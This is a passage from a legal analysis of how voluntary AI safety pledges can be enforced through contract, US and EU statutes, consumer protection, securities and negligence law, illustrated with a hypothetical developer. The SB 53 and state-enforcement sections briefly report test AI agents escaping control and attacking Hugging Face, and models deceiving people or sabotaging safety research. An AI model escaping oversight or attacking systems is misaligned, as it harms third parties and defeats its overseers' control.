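The injunction has to come in time. If Larkfield lets people download the model, no court can retrieve the copies. If Larkfield runs the model on its own servers, a court can order the company to switch it off, but someone may already have used it to do harm. John Bridge made a similar objection to relying on injunctions to enforce the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. He pointed out that a developer is unlikely to announce that it is about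 to break its promise, and could break it before anyone reached a court.

The ministry's contract requires Larkfield to give 30 days' notice before releasing a model that scores above 50. If Larkfield gives that notice, the ministry has time to ask for a temporary injunction, which an English judge can grant within days, or within hours in an emergency. The judge would consider whether there was a serious case to try, whether damages would be enough, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Federal courts in the United States also consider the public interest, which should help a claimant trying to prevent a biological attack. If Larkfield gives no notice, the ministry will depend on its auditors or a whistleblower to find out.

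A temporary injunction can be risky for the claimant. In England, the claimant usually has to promise to compensate the defendant if the court later decides it should not have granted the order. A three-month delay could cost Larkfield £40 million, which a testing institute might not be able to pay. A ministry enforcing its own contract would ordinarily have to make the same promise.

An institute that relies on a deed should also pay Larkfield a token sum, because courts do not normally order specific performance for a party that has given nothing in return. In *Mountford v Scott* (1975), the Court of Appeal enforced an option to buy a house even though the buyer had paid only £1 for the option.

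### Agreeing on a sum in advance

The ministry can avoid proving its loss if the contract states what Larkfield must pay for breaking the promise. English courts will not enforce such a sum if it is a penalty, but the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) gave parties more freedom to set the amount.

Makdessi had sold control of a large Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the unpaid part of the price and have to sell his remaining shares for less than their full value. The Court enforced both terms, although neither bore any relation to the buyer's loss. According to the leading judgment, which the National Archives reproduces, a clause is a penalty if the burden it imposes for a breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in performance, and that interest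 can go beyond compensation. The buyer had paid for a business whose value depended on the sellers' loyalty, and no court could value that loyalty exactly.

An older case discussed in the judgment is even closer to a safety pledge. In *Clydebank Engineering v Yzquierdo y Castaneda* (1904), a Scottish shipbuilder had agreed to pay the Spanish government £500 for each week it was late in delivering warships. The shipbuilder argued that Spain had lost nothing, because warships do not earn money. The House of Lords made the shipbuilder pay. A government may value safety from biological weapons for much the same reason it values a navy, and may find it just as hard to state that value in pounds.

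Suppose the ministry and Larkfield agree on £10 million:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Licence fee | £4 million |
| Ministry's provable loss | £60,000 |
| Agreed sum | £10 million |
| Larkfield's extra profit from not waiting for a filter | £40 million |
| Agreed sum that would cancel that profit if Larkfield had an even chance of having to pay | £80 million |

The £10 million is more than 160 times the ministry's provable loss, but a judge should compare it with the ministry's interest in keeping dangerous models off the market. The Supreme Court also said judges should start from a strong presumption in favour of terms negotiated by well-advised parties of similar bargaining power. Larkfield would argue that the ministry was buying software for planning applications and had no particular interest in biological risk. A health ministry or a testing institute could rebut this argument more easily.

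Even if the sum is enforceable, Larkfield would be £30 million better off after paying it. An agreed sum of £80 million would be a better deterrent, but it is twenty times the licence fee, and a judge might well find it extravagant. A charge of £1 million for each day the model was available without a filter might be easier to defend, because it would increase with the danger, as the charge in *Clydebank* increased with the delay.

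The penalty rule applies only to the consequences of a breach, so careful drafting can sometimes avoid it. The ministry could agree to pay £3 million for access and another £1 million only if Larkfield followed its framework. Larkfield would then have to earn the extra payment, though the ministry could not withhold more than the price. Alternatively, Larkfield could agree to pay £80 million if it released an unfiltered model, without promising not to release one. Judges look at the substance of such terms, so they might still apply the penalty rule. This would also be a weaker safety commitment, because Larkfield would be free to release a dangerous model if it paid.

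American courts focus more on loss. In California, the sum in a business contract must bear a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have anticipated when they made the contract. Larkfield would argue that the harm to a planning department was close to zero.

### The Windfall Clause's remedies problem

Bridge considered the lack of adequate remedies a serious problem for the Windfall Clause. He imagined a developer that had promised 10 per cent of its profits above a very high threshold and was about to reach it. If the developer sold its technology to a company that had made no such promise, the intended recipient of the money would have to prove how much it had lost. A judge might dismiss that loss as "remote speculation", especially if the developer had hidden the evidence.

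Bridge doubted that a court would order the developer to keep its promise rather than pay damages. The clause is a promise to pay money, and judges usually consider damages an adequate remedy for breaking such a promise. They also will not make a defendant break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A developer could therefore keep its promise and certainly pay its 10 per cent, or break it and perhaps pay less, or nothing. Economists call breaking a contract "efficient breach" when it costs less than keeping it. Bridge acknowledged that his calculation left out reputation and the motives of a developer's staff.

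Besides having the recipient give consideration, he suggested several improvements:

- Independent experts chosen in advance could decide how likely the windfall was.
- The developer could agree in the contract that a windfall was not remote speculation, so that it could not argue the opposite in court.
- The contract could name specific performance as the main remedy.
- The developer could promise a special class of shares instead of money, since courts are readier to order the transfer of something unique.

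Bridge did not think these changes would solve the problem. Developers would try to appoint experts who were sceptical about AI, and a judge might treat the agreed statement about a windfall as a penalty. English judges also resist clauses that specify when they must order specific performance, though Bridge thought such a clause might still discourage a breach.

Larkfield's promise is easier to enforce by court order in one respect, because damages would be a poor substitute for keeping a dangerous model off the market. Having an expert settle disputes would also suit this promise, since a laboratory can judge a filter more reliably than anyone can forecast a windfall. But if Larkfield had already licensed the September model to a cloud company that knew nothing of the promise, an English court might still refuse to make Larkfield break that licence.

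### False statements to the US government

Larkfield's engineers may know about a breach long before any customer does, but they cannot normally sue on a customer's contract. They may have another way to sue if the customer is the US government. Suppose a federal health agency pays Larkfield $6 million in 24 monthly instalments, under a contract that requires the company to follow its framework. Larkfield states in each invoice that it is doing so. In October, a month after releasing the unfiltered model, it sends its usual invoice for $250,000.

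Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim that in 2024 ranged from about $14,000 to $28,000. Recklessness about the truth counts as knowledge. A company that breaks a promise is liable only if it also misled the government in order to be paid, as Larkfield did in its October invoice. If Larkfield never intended to follow the framework when it won the contract, its earlier invoices might be false claims too. An untrue statement on its website would count only if Larkfield had used it to get federal money.

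The false statement must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the parents of a teenager who had died after treatment at a mental health clinic alleged that the clinic had billed the government for care by unqualified staff. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if leaving out violations makes it misleading, but it called the test for materiality "demanding". If the government knows of a violation and pays the claim anyway, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

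Larkfield would argue that the agency was paying for a working model and would have paid anyway. The agency could help its case by stating in the contract that compliance with the framework affects its decision to pay. A January 2025 executive order directed agencies to include a similar term about anti-discrimination law. Such a term is useful evidence, but it is not conclusive under *Escobar*.

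An engineer who knows the model's score can start the case herself on the government's behalf. She files her complaint confidentially, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If the case succeeds, she normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money, or 25 to 30 per cent if she pursued it without the department. The Act also prohibits her employer from retaliating against her. However, the department can have her case dismissed. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida also held that whistleblower suits under the Act are unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had upheld them.

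Whistleblowers have already used the Act to sue over technical safeguards. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a suit by a former employee, Brian Markus, who alleged that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. Markus received $2.61 million. The requirements concerned how the company protected information, not whether its engines worked. Larkfield's framework similarly has little to do with how well its model serves the agency.

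The sums could be much smaller in Larkfield's case. If the service worked fully, a court might find that the agency had lost little or nothing, and Larkfield would owe little more than the penalty for one invoice. Even if the court treated the whole $250,000 as a loss, Larkfield would owe $750,000 plus the penalty and could leave the model on the market.

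## What law besides contract reaches a broken pledge?

Larkfield's website pledge was probably never a contract, but California could still fine the company for breaking it, because a state statute now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York will soon have a similar law, and the European Union has a stricter one. Authorities can also act against a company that misleads consumers, and misled investors can sue. A person injured by a model can use its developer's framework as evidence of carelessness.

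### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most capable models, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The operative section also requires the developer to comply with that framework. These duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

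Suppose Larkfield is that large. To win a penalty under SB 53 for the September release, the state's attorney general would have to prove that the framework required an approved filter and that Larkfield released the model without one. The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone paid for the promise or relied on it, or that Larkfield intended to be legally bound. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

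They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Larkfield made an extra £40 million by not waiting for a filter, so the fine would be a minor business cost unless a judge counted one release as many violations. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, so the hospital and the San Francisco resident cannot. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that whistleblowers inside a company can sue if it retaliates against them.

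The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that it could. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

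That dispute resembles a contract case because it depends on what the document means. If a court adopted the watchdog's reading, OpenAI's honest mistake might excuse its statements that it had complied, but it would not clearly excuse the release, because the good-faith exemption covers only statements.

Developers can still lawfully weaken their frameworks under SB 53, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law requires little, since a company adopts "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and may change it, but may not violate it or lie about it. Larkfield could have deleted its sentence in August, explained that its competitors were selling similar models, and released its own in September without breaching the disclosure duty. In February 2026, after the statute had taken effect,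 Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause and published its reasons with the new version of its framework.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this flexibility. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state evidence for writing better rules later. That is a good reason to let companies revise a test that does not work, but a less convincing reason to let them drop a safeguard because it has become expensive.

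The statute's limits became clearer in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company might still breach its framework during an incident it does not have to report. The attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill that would impose "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

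### New York and the European Union

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
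| Can a developer weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Probably on similar terms | Only if it still controls the risks adequately |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act close to California's law. The amendments use California's revenue threshold and lower the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

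A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the RAISE Act, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office specifies what a framework must contain, New York's regime could differ from California's in an important way. Illinois has also enacted a law on frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

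The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on some developers, including Larkfield, whatever they have promised. A company offering a model with "systemic risk" in the EU must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Pledges come under the Act through a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet their duties under the Act.

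A signatory may change its framework, but it must record how and why. It must also keep the risks acceptable, so publishing an explanation would not be enough if Larkfield removed its only effective protection against biological misuse. The Commission would have to prove that Larkfield had intentionally or negligently failed to meet its duties under the Act. It could fine the company, or require it to restrict or withdraw the model, which goes further than anything in SB 53. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these provisions yet.

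The Act also lets the Commission make a voluntary promise binding. If the Commission is considering action over a systemic risk and the developer offers to take particular precautions, the Commission can make those precautions compulsory by a formal decision. The promise doesn't need a deed or anything given in return, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks it.

### When a broken pledge misleads consumers

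The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To establish deception, it has to show three things:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. Consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
3. The point was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the statement. Elon Musk's false-advertising claim against OpenAI failed on the reliance requirement.

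*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the White House announced the first commitments, argues that the FTC can enforce them. Senior officials from each company publicly affirmed the commitments, and several companies repeated them on their websites. Some were specific enough to check, such as the promises to test models and to report their abilities and limits. The FTC also had precedents in its many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, which were voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

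According to the commentary, words such as "prioritizing" give companies leeway, but the FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". The commentary also acknowledges that most of the agency's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

The argument is strongest for a promise about the product people are buying. Larkfield's pledge is less clearly material, because its customers might not care how the company treats a different model. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it could also point to the hospital whose ethics committee insisted on such a pledge. Larkfield could try to show that almost all its other customers chose its model on price and quality.

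Deception law punishes companies for misleading people, and changing a pledge does not by itself mislead anyone. Someone who subscribes after a company has openly dropped a pledge cannot easily claim that the old version misled them. Existing customers have a better complaint if they paid because of the old promise. In 2004 the FTC objected when Gateway Learning, an educational company, weakened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information that customers had already supplied. Safety pledges seldom involve such an obvious group of people who gave something up under the earlier terms.

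The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company made no promise or false statement. The agency has to prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the harm. Releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons might meet that test, but the FTC would need evidence that an injury was likely, not just possible.

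The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often obtains an order, commonly lasting twenty years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that its assurances about tracking users of Apple's Safari browser had violated an earlier order. An order requiring Larkfield to follow its published safety procedures could therefore matter much more than the original pledge.

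In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC does not appear to have charged either company.

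State attorneys general have similar powers and have already gone to court. California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

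The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers practices likely to deceive the public and lets the state base a claim on violations of other laws. The state does not have to prove that anyone lost money, and it can seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself and does not depend on a pledge.

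OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Even if every major laboratory has identified the same technical problem, that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

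European consumer law comes closer to punishing the breach of a voluntary promise. Under a 2005 EU directive, a trader that breaks a code of conduct can be found to have misled consumers if it said it was bound by the code, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Seoul commitments might count as a code of conduct, but the companies called them voluntary, which makes it hard to show that they claimed to be bound.

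### Investors and injured people

An investor who sues for securities fraud in the United States generally has to prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused a financial loss. A promise counts as false if the company never meant to keep it. The fund that put $200 million into Larkfield would therefore need evidence that the company was already planning an unfiltered release when it made the pledge, or that it hid a change of plan while selling shares.

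General statements of principle rarely support a claim that a company misled its investors. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), investors argued that the company's ethics code had misled them because the chief executive had broken it. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the code aspirational. Specific statements about safety are riskier for a company. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale, a Brazilian mining company, alleging that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle.

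Negligence law compensates people for injuries caused by a lack of reasonable care. Breaking a promise or misleading people is not in itself negligence, but a framework can help show what a careful developer would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way. It relies on a 1932 case in which tugboats without working radio receivers lost their cargo. Going without a radio was common in the industry, but the court found it unreasonable because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo.

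Larkfield's framework would be useful evidence that the company knew about the biological risk and thought a filter was practical. "Legal force" is too strong a term, however, because a company's own rules do not settle what the law requires. In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), one operagoer fell on another while returning to his seat in the dark. New York's highest court held that the opera house's failure to follow its own rules, which demanded more than ordinary care, did not by itself make it liable. As in a contract claim, the injured person would also have to prove that the missing filter caused the harm.

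### How many of the 2023 commitments did companies keep?

A deception case depends on evidence of what a company did, and outsiders often have little of it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected the public evidence on all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined the original fifteen.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for each item that its own publications showed it had satisfied. They used material available by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. The two agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

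The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, while Apple came last with 13.3. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 for the eight that signed that September. Results on particular commitments and items varied even more:

| What companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92.2 per cent on average |
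| Rewarding people who report flaws | 34.4 per cent on average |
| Protecting model weights | About 17 per cent on average |
| Reporting what their models can do | All 16 companies |
| Testing for every listed kind of risk | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Google and Inflection only |
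| Supporting efforts to help citizens understand AI | None |

The highest average is inflated because companies that did not make sound or image generators got those points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 83.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies.

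These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company might have good reason to keep its security measures secret. A company could therefore score zero without breaking a commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A point can also be too generous. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

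The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since it has no scores from before the companies signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because their practices already fitted the list. A regulator could use the results to decide which companies to ask for documents, but would need those documents to prove that a company had broken a commitment.

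### Does reputation hold companies to their pledges?

Some pledges may not need a court to enforce them. A developer wants customers, investors and researchers to trust it, and it could lose that trust by breaking a prominent promise. Public criticism is also faster than a lawsuit and does not require consideration, a named promisee or proof of loss.

Google's experience in 2025 gives this argument some support. In March, the company released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation that critics expected under its public commitments. After they complained, it published a short document in April and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the company said it was honouring them. The critics' complaints may have prompted the documents, but Google published them after people had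 started using the model.

Reputation works less well when outsiders cannot check whether a promise is being kept. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the research team had never received anything close to that share. The figure was precise, but the public could not check whether OpenAI was meeting it, and the report appeared only after the team had broken up.

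The White House scores fit the view that companies keep the promises that bring them visible benefits. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell the models, while few gave evidence of protecting their model weights. But companies might also score this way because they keep their security measures secret, so the scores are weak evidence for this view.

Even when people notice a breach, they may not punish it. A hospital that depends on Larkfield's model may not switch because the company broke its pledge by releasing a different model, and a researcher may find that other laboratories have weakened their pledges too. Well-informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic deserved criticism for withdrawing its pledge to pause. Concern for reputation can also encourage companies to make vague pledges, because journalists can more easily show that a company exceeded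 a numerical limit than that it failed to be "responsible".

Bad publicity deters a developer least when breaking the promise is most profitable. Larkfield might accept months of it for an extra £40 million, especially if the model put the company permanently ahead of its rivals. It might also escape the publicity altogether, since the score of 70 is in its own records.
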